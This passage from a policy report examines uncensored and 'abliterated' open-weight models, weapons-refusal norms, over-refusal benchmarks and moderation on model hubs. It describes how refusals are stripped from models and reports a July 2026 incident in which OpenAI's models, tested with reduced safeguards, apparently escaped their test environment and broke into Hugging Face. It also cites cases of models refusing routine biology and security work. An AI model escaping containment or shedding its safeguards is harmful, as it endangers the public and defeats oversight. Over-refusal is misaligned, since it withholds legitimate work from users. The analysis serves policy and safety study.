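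Nous Research may also have left weapons out because they are hard to score simply. Many questions that mention a pathogen or a reactor are harmless, and a test that rewarded every refusal would reward refusing to help a student. But suicide is also hard to score this way, since the best response is often a sympathetic conversation, and the team still included it when it went through 32 kinds of refusal and decided which were right.

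### Companies that sell access

Venice.ai and Abliteration.ai run uncensored models on their own machines, so their customers cannot remove whatever checks the companies add.

Venice sells uncensored models alongside mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. 10a Labs lists its main uncensored text model at 20 cents per million tokens (fragments of words) of input, which is several long novels' worth of text. Venice charges more for a role-play version, sells image generators for sexual content, and offers one model altered with Heretic. Its customers can therefore switch between a model that refuses weapons questions and one that probably does not. Even if Venice's terms of service forbid customers to do weapons work, the model would still answer unless Venice also screened their requests.

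Abliteration.ai has gone further and made the lack of refusals its selling point. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, the Palo Alto start-up promises AI that "doesn't say no". Its latest product is an altered version of GLM-5.3, the successor to the Chinese model that CAISI tested. The company claims on its website that the alteration doesn't change the model's reasoning or coding ability. Few people own the hardware to run a model of that size, but users of a hosted service don't need it.

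The company advertises a model without refusals, but a spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models will not generate text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm and cannot produce images or video. The company has therefore kept or restored some refusals, which suggests that it could add others. It did not mention weapons among its limits. Its work on preventing violence could eventually cover weapons of mass destruction, though the company has not said how or when.

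For now the company leaves most limits to its customers, who can use its moderation layer to block subjects they choose. That suits a firm with a public chatbot, which can block its users' questions about weapons. But the layer does nothing when the customer wants a weapon, because that customer will leave it off. Without robust identity checks, the company may also not know who the customer is.

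### How firm are these limits?

| Practice | Who follows it | What it does when somebody asks for weapons help |
|---|---|---|
| No stated limit | Weidmann, in defending Heretic | Nothing: the model answers if it can |
| Warning only | Hartford's essay; many model pages | Makes the user responsible, but the model still answers if it can |
| Access on request | Any uploader on Hugging Face can choose it | Lets the producer turn somebody away before the download |
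| Limits chosen by the customer | Abliteration.ai's moderation layer | Blocks the request only if the customer wants it blocked |
| Limit at child abuse and self-harm | Abliteration.ai; Nous Research, in its scoring | Nothing, because the subject is outside the limit |
| Limit at weapons | None of these makers has announced one | A hosted service could refuse; a downloaded copy would refuse until somebody altered it again |

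A warning is the weakest of these. It might make someone who is only curious hesitate, but it won't deter a person who has already decided to hurt people. It mainly protects the producer, who can cite it afterwards.

When a producer grants access only on request, users must have an account and apply, which leaves a record, and the producer must decide whether to approve them. But the producer usually sees little more than an account name, and a single approved user can post the model elsewhere without requiring approval.

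If the producer of a downloadable model kept the weapons refusals and removed all the others, the next producer could remove those too. A weapons limit in open weights therefore needs a norm that most producers share. A hosted service such as Abliteration.ai could refuse weapons requests without persuading anyone else, although its statements about what it blocks come from a spokesperson and need independent testing.

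### Why children and self-harm come first

Nous Research and Abliteration.ai chose similar exceptions, and neither has publicly explained why it left out weapons. Several reasons are likely.

The law is one reason for a company to treat sexual images of children differently from advice about weapons. In many countries such images are illegal to make or possess, and in some the ban extends to generated images or to text. A company whose model produced this material might itself be breaking the law. With weapons advice, someone else would usually still have to commit the crime, so the company can more easily see the user as the only person responsible.

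Makers of uncensored models also regularly have to decide what to do about characters who are minors, because many of them make models for sexual role-play. A maker can publish dozens of these models without ever having to think about weapons.

Commercial cost also matters. A company that blocks sexual content about children loses almost no customers it would be willing to acknowledge. But questions about weapons overlap with chemistry, medicine, history, fiction and computer security, so a crude filter for them would bring back many of the refusals that customers pay to avoid.

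The victims are also easier to identify. The NPR story carried by WXXI News mentions parents who have accused chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves. Such parents can sue, speak to reporters and ask a named company to explain itself. The people a biological weapon might kill cannot yet be identified, so nobody campaigns on their behalf in the same way.

Not every altered model refuses requests about child abuse, however. When the Financial Times and the security company Alice tested altered models, a version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote stories describing child sexual abuse, according to The Irish Times. Automated removal of refusals also removes them on that subject unless someone restores them, and whoever altered this model had not. The clearest exceptions for child abuse come from organisations with names, staff and customers, which suggests that exposure to law and publicity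 explains the exceptions at least as much as the makers' convictions do. Supporters of the weapons-refusal norm can take some encouragement from this, since companies that object to refusals in general have accepted an exception where the stigma and legal danger were high and the commercial cost was low.

### Do the producers' arguments cover weapons?

Hartford's case for many different models is persuasive on politics, religion and sex, where people disagree deeply about what a chatbot should be willing to discuss. It is much less persuasive on weapons of mass destruction. Nearly every state has joined the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and hardly any party or religion would ask for a model that helps make them. A producer could give each of Hartford's groups its own model and keep the weapons refusals in all of them.

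The most common practical defence of uncensored models is security research, which Abliteration.ai's co-founder cites. SC Media reports that some cybersecurity firms find these models valuable for realistic attack exercises, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves. The firms that want uncensored models need help with hacking, not with pathogens.

A few researchers need to see what a model without safeguards says about weapons, as SecureBio did when it tested OpenAI's new model. Makers of uncensored models can fairly reply that such arrangements favour people with connections and that independent researchers may never be invited. Hosted services with proper identity checks could serve more researchers.

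Privacy is a weaker argument for uncensored models than their makers tend to assume. A person who runs an open-weight model at home has the same privacy whether or not anyone has removed its refusals. Removing them helps only with questions the original model would have declined, so the makers need a reason besides privacy why those answers should be available.

The comparison with a knife or a search engine also has problems. Unlike a knife, a model can encourage its user. Samuel Hunter, the NCITE scientist, told NPR that some abliterated models have a "bubbly persona" that congratulates a user on planning a bomb, and he worried about the effect on someone with no other company. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert cited by SC Media, compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and expected people to use them for harm. A search engine's owner can also keep records of what people look for, but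 no company is in that position when a model runs on a private laptop.

Weidmann's point about power is harder to answer. If only the powerful have unrestricted models, he told NPR, they "will lock in power structure forever". This inequality already exists, since developers have versions of their own models without refusals and decide which outsiders may use them. Wider access could reduce the advantage that large companies and states have in writing code, analysing government documents or defending computer networks.

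For weapons of mass destruction, wider access would not have that effect. When an individual gets better advice on making a pathogen, a state with its own weapons scientists loses nothing, and everyone else becomes less safe. Gizmodo reported a related complaint about Abliteration.ai from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who found it alarming that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without regulation.

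Weidmann could accept this and still ask who decides what counts as help with weapons. If a few companies decide, they may include ordinary biology and chemistry. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, customers complained that it refused such questions.

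## Do excessive refusals weaken support for refusing weapons help?

The customers who complained about Claude Fable 5 wanted answers to ordinary questions about biology and chemistry. One argument holds that refusals like these do more than annoy people, because they turn people against refusals in general. It has four steps:

1. Models refuse many harmless requests.
2. People who meet these refusals come to see all refusals as arbitrary.
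3. They switch to models that refuse nothing.
4. The refusal to help with weapons disappears along with the refusals that annoyed them.

If all four claims are true, a developer whose models refuse too much weakens the norm of refusing weapons help. The evidence is much better for the claims about models than for those about people.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal often happens because a harmless request contains a word that sounds dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Researchers have measured the problem since 2023, when XSTest tested models on 250 safe prompts that sound alarming. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 prompts and 32 models. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, summarise both tests and report that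 in OR-Bench, models with stronger safety training also tended to refuse harmless prompts more often.

Models may be able to refuse harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 open-weight models between refusing harmless prompts and answering harmful ones. On the OR-Bench prompts, the models' over-refusal rates ranged from 0.26 to 40.7 per cent. Llama-3-8B refused 11.1 per cent of the harmless prompts, including a request for help with a website about free speech and debatable topics. Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8 per cent and was slightly less likely than Llama to give a harmful answer. Most of the models are small, and some are several years old. The two AI models used as judges also often disagreed about which answers were harmful, though they rarely disagreed about over-refusal.

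On many everyday subjects, current models from the large companies rarely refuse harmless requests. In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that the model refused 0.17 per cent of harmless questions about elections and 0.01 per cent of those about diet and fitness. Opus 5 completed 99.8 per cent of permitted cybersecurity tasks, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 completed 91.6 per cent. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the cybersecurity test left out extra safeguards that customers may encounter.

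Customers notice those extra safeguards most. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, it said the model's cybersecurity filters would still block some harmless uses, because its greater hacking ability called for a wider margin of safety. Anthropic also said this would happen less often than it did with Fable 5's filters at launch.

Over-refusal is far more common in biology. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and software on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that hid a hazard in the attached data. The combinations refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the hazardous ones, and nearly all refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. The team thinks the safeguards react to alarming words, which were more common in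 the routine tasks. It accepts that a cautious developer might reasonably decline some of those tasks.

Most of these refusals came from the companies' filters, not the models' training. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4 per cent. Open-weight models can run without such filters, so someone tired of the filters can download an ordinary model and doesn't need an uncensored one.

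Weidener and colleagues compared 19 models on protein design. Their test is unrelated to the Nous Research test of the same name. They kept the task the same and changed only the protein, which ranged from a harmless human protein to a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. Even the riskiest version had a legitimate research purpose. A separate set of 15 requests had an openly harmful aim. The table combines these results with figures from the public leaderboard of Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company where the team works.

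| Model | Harmless protein, % refused | Regulated pathogen or toxin, research purpose, % refused | Openly harmful aim, % refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 | 100 | 100 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 82 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 17 | 96 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0 | 7 | 89 |
| GLM-5 | 0 | 9 | 73 |

Grok and Gemini refused nearly everything with an openly harmful aim and almost nothing harmless. Nemotron, an open-weight model from the chip company Nvidia, came close to this. Fifteen requests are too few to prove that these models would resist a clever user, and both biology teams work at companies that probably have an interest in models that answer. But the results show that a model can refuse dangerous requests without also refusing a third of harmless ones.

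Even low refusal rates can be a nuisance when a model works through a long task alone, because one refusal can end the whole task. If each of 20 steps has a 2 per cent chance of triggering a refusal, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

so a third of such tasks would fail. As people hand over longer jobs to models, a rate that once seemed trivial may become a common complaint.

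### Do people decide that all refusals are arbitrary?

There are reasons to think some refusals are arbitrary. Weidener and colleagues gave a set of models the same biology prompts, and refusal rates ranged from under 1 per cent to about 95 per cent. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the political information a model withholds varies with its maker, the language of the question and the region concerned. Someone who gets an answer from one model and a refusal from another may reasonably conclude that the rule depends on the company and has little to do with danger.

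Refusals to help with weapons look different, at least in the clearest cases. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, distinguishes refusals that nearly all developers share, such as those on instructions for making weapons, from refusals peculiar to one model, such as those on certain questions about Chinese politics. A user who compares several models could therefore see that the weapons refusal isn't one company's arbitrary choice. But few users probably make that comparison, and developers no longer agree when a biology question is only loosely connected with weapons.

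The evidence that people generalise from a bad refusal is anecdotal. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a researcher describes leaving the company's coding assistant to work through the night before a deadline. It stopped with a message about biological security risks and an invitation to apply for trusted access, which gives approved users fewer restrictions. The researcher had reported a similar problem about a year earlier. The post's title calls the policy censorship, but the researcher is complaining about blocked scientific work and does not defend helping anyone with weapons.

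For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a forum where people discuss running models on their own computers. They closely read 134 posts and their comments, sampled from the forum's busiest discussions between March 2023 and January 2025. Members called the safety filters of commercial models "paternalistic" and compared a model limited for safety to a blunt knife. They liked being able to set their own safety standards and worried little about misuse, since they thought bad actors would exist with or without open models.

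This is what the argument predicts, but members may have disliked refusals before they encountered one. They had already chosen a forum about running their own models, and many had other reasons to run them, such as privacy, reliability and cost. One researcher did the coding, and Lee and colleagues do not count how many members held each view. In one thread about what people wanted from a future Gemma model, members asked Google to relax overly strict filters, which suggests that they did not consider every refusal illegitimate.

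### The Hugging Face attack

The best-documented case of people abandoning models that refused them involves Hugging Face, the largest model hub. AI agents broke into its internal systems over a weekend in July 2026. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security staff then wanted a model to help them work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions.

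The company's staff first sent the real attack commands and malicious code to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own machines, so no stolen passwords or attack data left the company. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

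OpenAI then disclosed that the attackers were its own models. According to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026), OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately reduced, and they had escaped from the test environment. The attacking models therefore had fewer restrictions than the models the defenders first tried.

The incident shows that a refusal can do real damage, since every hour of delay might have helped the intruder. The defenders also switched models during the emergency. But they don't mention an altered copy, and they did not object to models refusing weapons help. The company says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines.

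*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle "without issue". He was discussing cyber defence, but taken literally his rule would also cover biology, because CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more readily than the American models did. This is the clearest example of a mistaken refusal in one field becoming an argument against limits in others, and it came from a politically influential person who already had views about regulation. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, praised them because they let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission".

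Rob T. Lee, a former head of research at the security training institute SANS who co-wrote a post-mortem on the attack, advises security teams to test an open-weight model before they need one. If companies take that advice, many will keep a less restricted model on hand for legitimate reasons. The standard version of GLM-5.2 would be enough, so this need not increase demand for uncensored copies.

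### R1 1776 and the refusals that few people defend

Removing refusals can be reputable. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained further to answer questions that the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. Perplexity advertised the model under its own name.

Outside China, few people would defend a refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, so Perplexity risked little disapproval by removing such refusals from a model. Its example may have made removing refusals in general more respectable. Supporters of uncensored models can fairly ask why Perplexity deserves praise for removing China's preferences from a model while Eric Hartford deserves criticism for removing what he regards as America's.

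A defender of the weapons-refusal norm can distinguish the refusals by subject. The political refusals protected a government from its own citizens' questions, which other developers' models answered, whereas nearly all developers share the weapons refusal, which protects strangers from being killed. Perplexity wanted R1 to answer questions on particular subjects, and that aim didn't require the model to help with weapons.

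### Why the weapons refusal goes with the rest

Most uncensored models are made with methods that weaken refusals in general rather than on one subject. For example, the abliterated models that Tech Against Terrorism tested answered nearly all its questions about attacks.

Over-refusal and this bundling probably have a common cause. Training seems to give a model a fairly general tendency to decline whatever resembles a forbidden request, which is why it sometimes declines harmless ones. Weakening that whole tendency is also easier than removing refusals on one subject, as Perplexity did, because the producer must then decide what the subject includes, collect suitable examples and check that the other refusals remain.

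A novelist whose model refuses to write a murder scene can accept the refusal, look for a less restrictive ordinary model, or download an uncensored copy. The uncensored copy will also try to answer questions about nerve agents, though the novelist never wanted that ability and will probably never use it.

A novelist who uses an uncensored model for fiction does no harm, but demand from novelists, role-players and programmers keeps the same files popular and easy to find for the rare person who wants help with a weapon. When thousands of people download a model for fiction, a download is no evidence of bad intentions, so other people have no reason to disapprove of it. A norm could stigmatize a model made for weapons work much more easily than a general model that happens to answer weapons questions.

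### Would narrower refusals keep more support?

The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He found that their belief in the legitimacy of the police and the courts explained whether they obeyed the law better than their fear of punishment did. They judged legitimacy largely by whether the authorities listened, treated people consistently and explained their decisions. Tyler relied on people's own reports of their conduct, mostly everyday offences such as speeding, and later researchers have disputed how far fair treatment itself causes obedience.

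Many refusals do badly by Tyler's criteria. Models differ widely in how they handle the same question, and Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8 per cent of the Claude models' refusals gave the same standard reason, which suggests that neither a person nor a model had weighed the individual request. Hugging Face's defenders had no quick way to prove who they were. Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, told SecureWorld that no leading provider offered verified investigators a way around the safeguards. That may be too strong, because OpenAI already had a trusted-access programme, but it admitted Hugging Face only after the attack.

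*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind SecureBio's biology test, proposes something closer to Tyler's idea of fairness. Models would refuse all general users on a very narrow set of the most dangerous subjects, answer verified scientists' questions about a middle group, and always answer questions about the rest. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts to show where the lines fall. Marshall and colleagues also want developers to draw the lines in the same place, so that nobody can get from one model what another refuses to provide. Common limits would make a refusal seem less like one company's arbitrary choice.

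Verifying users matters because a question's wording often doesn't show whether it is dangerous. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) gives the example of a question about how antibodies recognise viruses, which might come from a vaccine researcher or from somebody with worse intentions. A system that knows nothing about the person asking will refuse some scientists and help some attackers. But checking identities requires a hosted service, so the developer of an open-weight model that runs on a laptop must choose one set of refusals for everyone.

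A better explanation might not help much on its own. The researcher whose overnight work stopped had received a reason and an invitation to apply for access, and was still angry. Narrowing refusals would keep them from interrupting legitimate work, but it would also remove some of the safety margin that Anthropic kept for Fable 5.1. Models already miss many hidden hazards, and narrowing refusals carelessly to please scientists could make them miss more.

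Tyler's respondents also could not easily leave the jurisdiction of the Chicago police, whereas anyone can change models in minutes. Fairness may therefore matter less for keeping a particular user than for convincing producers that the weapons refusal is worth keeping. Producers have a reason to keep it if they think it is sensible, even if they find the other refusals silly, but those who have met only silly refusals may never have thought about the difference.

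### People who would switch anyway

Fixing mistaken refusals of biology questions would not win back users who want what developers deliberately withhold. Sexual role-play is among the most common stated purposes of uncensored models, and members of r/LocalLLaMA defended it as safer than conventional pornography. Companies that decline to write it usually do so as a product decision. Other users share Hartford's objection to any limits on a program they run themselves.

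Producers' choice of models to alter also suggests that over-refusal is only part of the explanation. In Al Hasan and Biswas's test, Qwen-2.5-7B refused hardly any harmless prompts, while Llama-3-8B refused about fourteen times as many. If mistaken refusals drove the demand, producers should have had much less interest in Qwen, yet Qwen's share of uncensored models grew sharply in 2025. This comparison is rough, since popularity also matters and both families come in many versions, but it does not support the idea that producers mainly target models that over-refuse.

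Reducing over-refusal would therefore probably keep some scientists, security staff and writers on ordinary models but leave most of the demand for uncensored ones in place. The role-players could still matter to the norm, because they have no use for weapons help. A model that refused it would serve them just as well, provided its producer made the effort to preserve that refusal.

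## What do model hubs forbid, and what do they remove?

Most known uncensored models reach their users through hubs, so a hub could require producers to preserve a model's refusals to help with weapons. Neither Hugging Face nor GitHub does this. Both judge an upload mainly by what its maker designed or advertised it for, and someone can publish a model that refuses nothing without mentioning any harmful purpose.

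### The written rules

Hugging Face opened its hub without a content policy. Its first terms of service, dated May 2021, allowed it to delete any content it found concerning and gave little further detail. The company wrote a policy after the dispute over GPT-4chan, but the August 2022 version had firm rules only for comments and discussions. Staff were still asking the public what the rules for models and data should be.

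Gorwa and Veale describe how a single list of restricted content replaced that arrangement in June 2023. By August the list included content that "promotes high-risk activities", with weapons development as the first example, ahead of self-harm, gambling and plagiarism. Because the rule applied to content that "promotes" such activities, a page urging people to build weapons would have broken it, but a page that merely described a model as willing to answer anything probably would not have.

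Hugging Face has since reworded the policy and may have dropped the weapons example. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reproduces part of the list as of May 2026 in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. That part restricts content designed to damage computer systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code.

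According to ConductAtlas, the policy also requires uploaders to take appropriate steps before posting a model to minimise the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas labels this a duty of Australian users. The clause is stricter than the others because it concerns what a model could do, whatever its maker intended. Stripping all the refusals from a model surely increases both risks, so a literal reading would catch many uncensored uploads from Australia. Hugging Face does not appear to read the clause that way, since its hub hosts thousands of uncensored models.

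According to another ConductAtlas entry, Hugging Face also reserves the right to restrict models case by case, even if they fall outside the listed categories. It can therefore delete a model advertised for weapons work without adding a new rule. But this power influences what producers make less than a published rule would, because they have little idea in advance of what the company will tolerate.

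GitHub's rule on AI tools bans projects that promote or suggest using language models to create child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. The list does not include weapons. The ban on extremist content would probably cover a project that wrote attack manuals for a terrorist group, but a project that offered chemical weapons advice to anyone, without promoting a cause, might not be covered until somebody broke a criminal law. GitHub also hosts the abliteration program Heretic, so it evidently does not treat removing refusals as a breach in itself.

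Civitai specialises in image-generating models, and its rules focus on sexual content, children and the likenesses of real people. Few people would go there for written advice about weapons. Ollama's library offers the Dolphin models by default, so it accepts models that don't refuse requests.

### When is a model "designed for" harm?

Gorwa and Veale describe three things a hub could consider when moderating a model: what its maker intended, what people have actually done with it, and what they could do with it. They compare these to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. Intent is the easiest for a hub to assess, because moderators can often infer it from a model's name and description. A hub must follow events outside its own site to learn about actual misuse, and it must test the model and anticipate how people might misuse it to judge possible misuse.

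GitHub looks at how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation contains, which sites it links to and what help its maintainers give. In 2023 Hugging Face said it would consider where a model came from, how its developers had handled it and how people had used it. Training data can also be evidence. If someone has fine-tuned a model on a collection of malicious code, the purpose is fairly plain. But abliteration adds no training data, so a moderator examining an abliterated model has little to go on besides the identity of the original model and what the uploader wrote.

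Suppose someone uploads the same model file three times. The first page describes the model as uncensored, the second advertises it for breaking into networks, and the third for making poisons. All three copies can do the same damage, but a hub that looks at intent would delete only the second and third.

This is defensible, since an advertisement attracts people who want that kind of help and signals to other producers that offering it is acceptable. A norm also largely concerns what people are willing to do openly. But uploaders soon learn to write less explicit pages. Gorwa and Veale recount that some uploaders on Civitai used coded training tricks to reproduce particular people without saying whom the model depicted.

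People who make these models tend to stress how general they are. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Weidmann, Heretic's author, as saying that removing refusals only "turns a model into an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research with colleagues laid the scientific basis for abliteration, said he felt "a bit torn" about it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that a determined criminal could remove the safeguards without help, but thought that giving everyone finished models was a different matter.

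GitHub faced the same problem earlier with hacking tools. It hosts the Metasploit Framework, a collection of ready-made attacks that security testers use to find weaknesses and that criminals could use to exploit them. In 2021 it removed demonstration code for attacking Microsoft's Exchange email software, which hacking groups were already attacking by other means. Security researchers protested because they routinely publish such code once a fix is available. GitHub then drafted a ban on malware that supports ongoing attacks, but after consulting users it adopted a narrower policy against using GitHub's own servers to deliver malware in attacks.

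GitHub thus settled on actual misuse as its test. This works for hacking because attacks are frequent and a company can often see when its servers are involved. A hub that applied the same test to weapons of mass destruction would have to wait for an attack before acting.

Gorwa and Veale also point out that a model is a tool that contains information. Researchers have found that GPT-J, the model on which GPT-4chan was based, memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data. A model can also combine facts from many sources into something that appeared in none of them. Nobody can open the file and list what it contains, and even someone with the full training data could miss dangerous advice that the model assembles from harmless pieces.

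These difficulties are real, but they involve fewer models than the size of the hub suggests. Producers were publishing about 338 uncensored originals a month in early 2026, so two full-time employees could review them all at an hour each. An hour would be enough to read a model's page and put a standard set of questions to a small model, but not to run the largest models or judge whether an answer about a pathogen was correct. Hugging Face would also have to decide what to do with models that failed, which is probably the greater obstacle.

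### The altered GLM-5.3

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. The version's name advertised it as abliterated for offensive cyber operations. Citing the cybersecurity publication Hive Security, the Kazakh news agency Qazinform reported in *Download AI models before it's too late* that Hugging Face removed it for breaching the hub's content policy. Stokel-Walker's November article about the removal links to Hive Security's account, so the two articles almost certainly concern the same model.

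Neither article identifies the clause the model broke. The most likely one is the ban on content designed to gain unauthorised access, because the model's name indicated that purpose. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed this model and left others.

The same account still had several altered models on the hub in November, including another abliterated GLM-5.3. The main visible differences were that this version's name did not mention offensive cyber and that users had to accept conditions before they could access the files. Its maker claimed that it refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. If the two versions were about equally capable, the removal probably made little difference to what a hacker could get from that account.

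Hugging Face does not seem to remove every model with an incriminating label either. Stokel-Walker found others whose makers openly marketed them for attacks. The makers of an altered version of GLM-5.3 said that in tests it had produced working ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes. In July the hub had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Perhaps the staff act mainly on complaints and nobody had complained about the models that stayed up, or perhaps they have not decided how to treat tools that honest security testers also want. The evidence fits both explanations.

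Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, found in September that the model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. After Anthropic's researchers removed its restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

The case concerned hacking, so it is only indirect evidence about weapons of mass destruction. It suggests that Hugging Face would remove a model whose name advertised help with biological weapons, particularly if somebody reported it. But almost no producers advertise such help, and the account's other version of GLM-5.3, which lacked the label, might answer the same questions.

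### Measures short of removal

Hubs have several milder measures than deletion, and Gorwa and Veale found that they generally prefer these when a model has any legitimate use.

| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | A user reports a page to the hub's staff | Somebody has to notice the problem first |
| Audience tag | The uploader marks a page as unsuitable for some visitors, who see a warning | Anyone can click past it |
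| Disabled demonstration | The hub switches off the window in which visitors try a model | Visitors can run the model elsewhere |
| Reduced visibility | The hub keeps a model out of its lists of popular models | People with the address can still download it |
| Gated access | Downloaders must log in, accept terms and share contact details | The uploader decides whom to admit |
| Removal or suspension | The hub disables the files or closes the account | Existing copies remain |

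Most of these measures make a model harder to come across by accident. They may put off a curious teenager, but they will hardly hinder someone looking for an uncensored model. Outsiders can't easily tell how often Hugging Face reduces a model's visibility, since it does not normally announce this.

Gated access could do more, but Gorwa and Veale found that Hugging Face did not, at the time, verify the contact details people supplied, and suggested that such a gate might be "friction theatre" rather than real protection. Hugging Face can run a stricter gate, as it did for the release of Llama 2, when it admitted only people whose email addresses were on a list supplied by Meta.

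Meta wanted that control, but the person who decides whom to admit to the altered GLM-5.3 that stayed up also advertises that the model rarely refuses. A gate would restrain weapons use more if the hub itself required it for altered copies of the most capable models and checked who was applying. That would be less drastic than a ban and would still let security researchers in. It would also cost money, and honest users would have to identify themselves to a company that many of them use because it asks for so little.

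### Malware and sexual images

Hubs act more readily against malware, which is of no legitimate use to someone who downloads it unknowingly. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face page that imitated an OpenAI privacy tool and installed a password-stealing program on Windows computers. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026) reports that the page topped the hub's trending list within 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads, although the attackers had probably inflated that figure. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) confirms that Hugging Face staff removed the page. HiddenLayer also found six more pages with a similar program, one of which offered an uncensored model.

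According to the Japanese news site Gigazine, a security researcher named Düzgün scanned more than three million repositories and found malware in five, all presented as uncensored models. One account had uploaded two of them in mid-November with the malicious code inactive. On 26 November it changed a part of the files that software reads when loading a model, which activated the code. The code stole saved passwords, targeted cryptocurrency wallets and used idle computers to mine digital currency.

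Hugging Face works with the company Protect AI, which scans models for malicious code, and eSafety notes that users can see the results before downloading. The scans did not prevent either incident, and outside researchers discovered both. A scanner can search for malicious code without anyone having to judge the uploader's intent, but no comparable scan exists for weapons knowledge. The November case also shows that a check at upload is not enough, because an account can change a model after it has passed.

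Malware may unintentionally strengthen the weapons norm a little. If downloading from unknown accounts becomes dangerous, established producers' names become more valuable, and they have more to lose from a scandal.

Sexual images are the other subject on which the rules are explicit. Hugging Face forbids sexual content involving minors and sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. The company treats consent as a general principle, and its *Announcing our new Community Policy* says the policy is meant to protect people's choice about what they see and how others represent them.

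Consent is a sensible basis for rules on fake pornography, which depicts an identifiable person who did not agree to it. It also explains the treatment of malware, which runs on a computer without its owner's agreement. But it is a poor basis for rules on weapons help, because the person asking consents and there is no identifiable victim to object. A hub that wants to restrict weapons help therefore needs a different reason, probably the scale of the possible harm.

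Explicit rules have not produced thorough enforcement. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. Hugging Face removed some of the models after the journalists sent it the addresses. The same month, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* described how users had moved thousands of models there from Civitai, which had just banned them. Such models' names and example images often made their purpose obvious, but moderators could not expect such clear signs from a general chatbot without refusals.

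Civitai banned all models of real people because pressure from payment processors, the companies that handle card payments, threatened its income. Criticism alone had achieved much less. When an artist objected to a model that copied his style, Civitai's staff sent him a mocking email and held a contest for the best imitation. The company tightened its written rules in 2023, but according to Gorwa and Veale, it seemed to review a model of a real person by hand only if the uploader had labelled it as one.

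### Would Nvidia make Hugging Face easier to influence?

In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, but the deal has not closed. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* reported in late October that the US Department of Justice was looking into the deal's effect on competition, and that Hugging Face was expected to become part of Nvidia in the first half of 2027.

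Condemnation should hurt the hub's owner more after the sale, because Nvidia has far more to lose than Hugging Face does now. It needs government permission to sell its advanced chips to many countries, so an administration that wanted uncensored models off the hub would have leverage. Nvidia's shareholders and large customers might also object if newspapers linked one of its products to a weapons plot.

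On the other hand, people often buy Nvidia's chips to run open-weight models, so the company profits from a large and varied hub. It has promised that developers will still be able to upload and download models, and that the hub will support competitors' hardware. Nvidia also has reason to be cautious because officials in the competition inquiry are worried about it controlling an important distribution point. If it began deleting versions of other companies' models, those companies could cite the deletions as evidence for that concern. A payment processor would also find it much harder to threaten Nvidia than a firm as small as Civitai.

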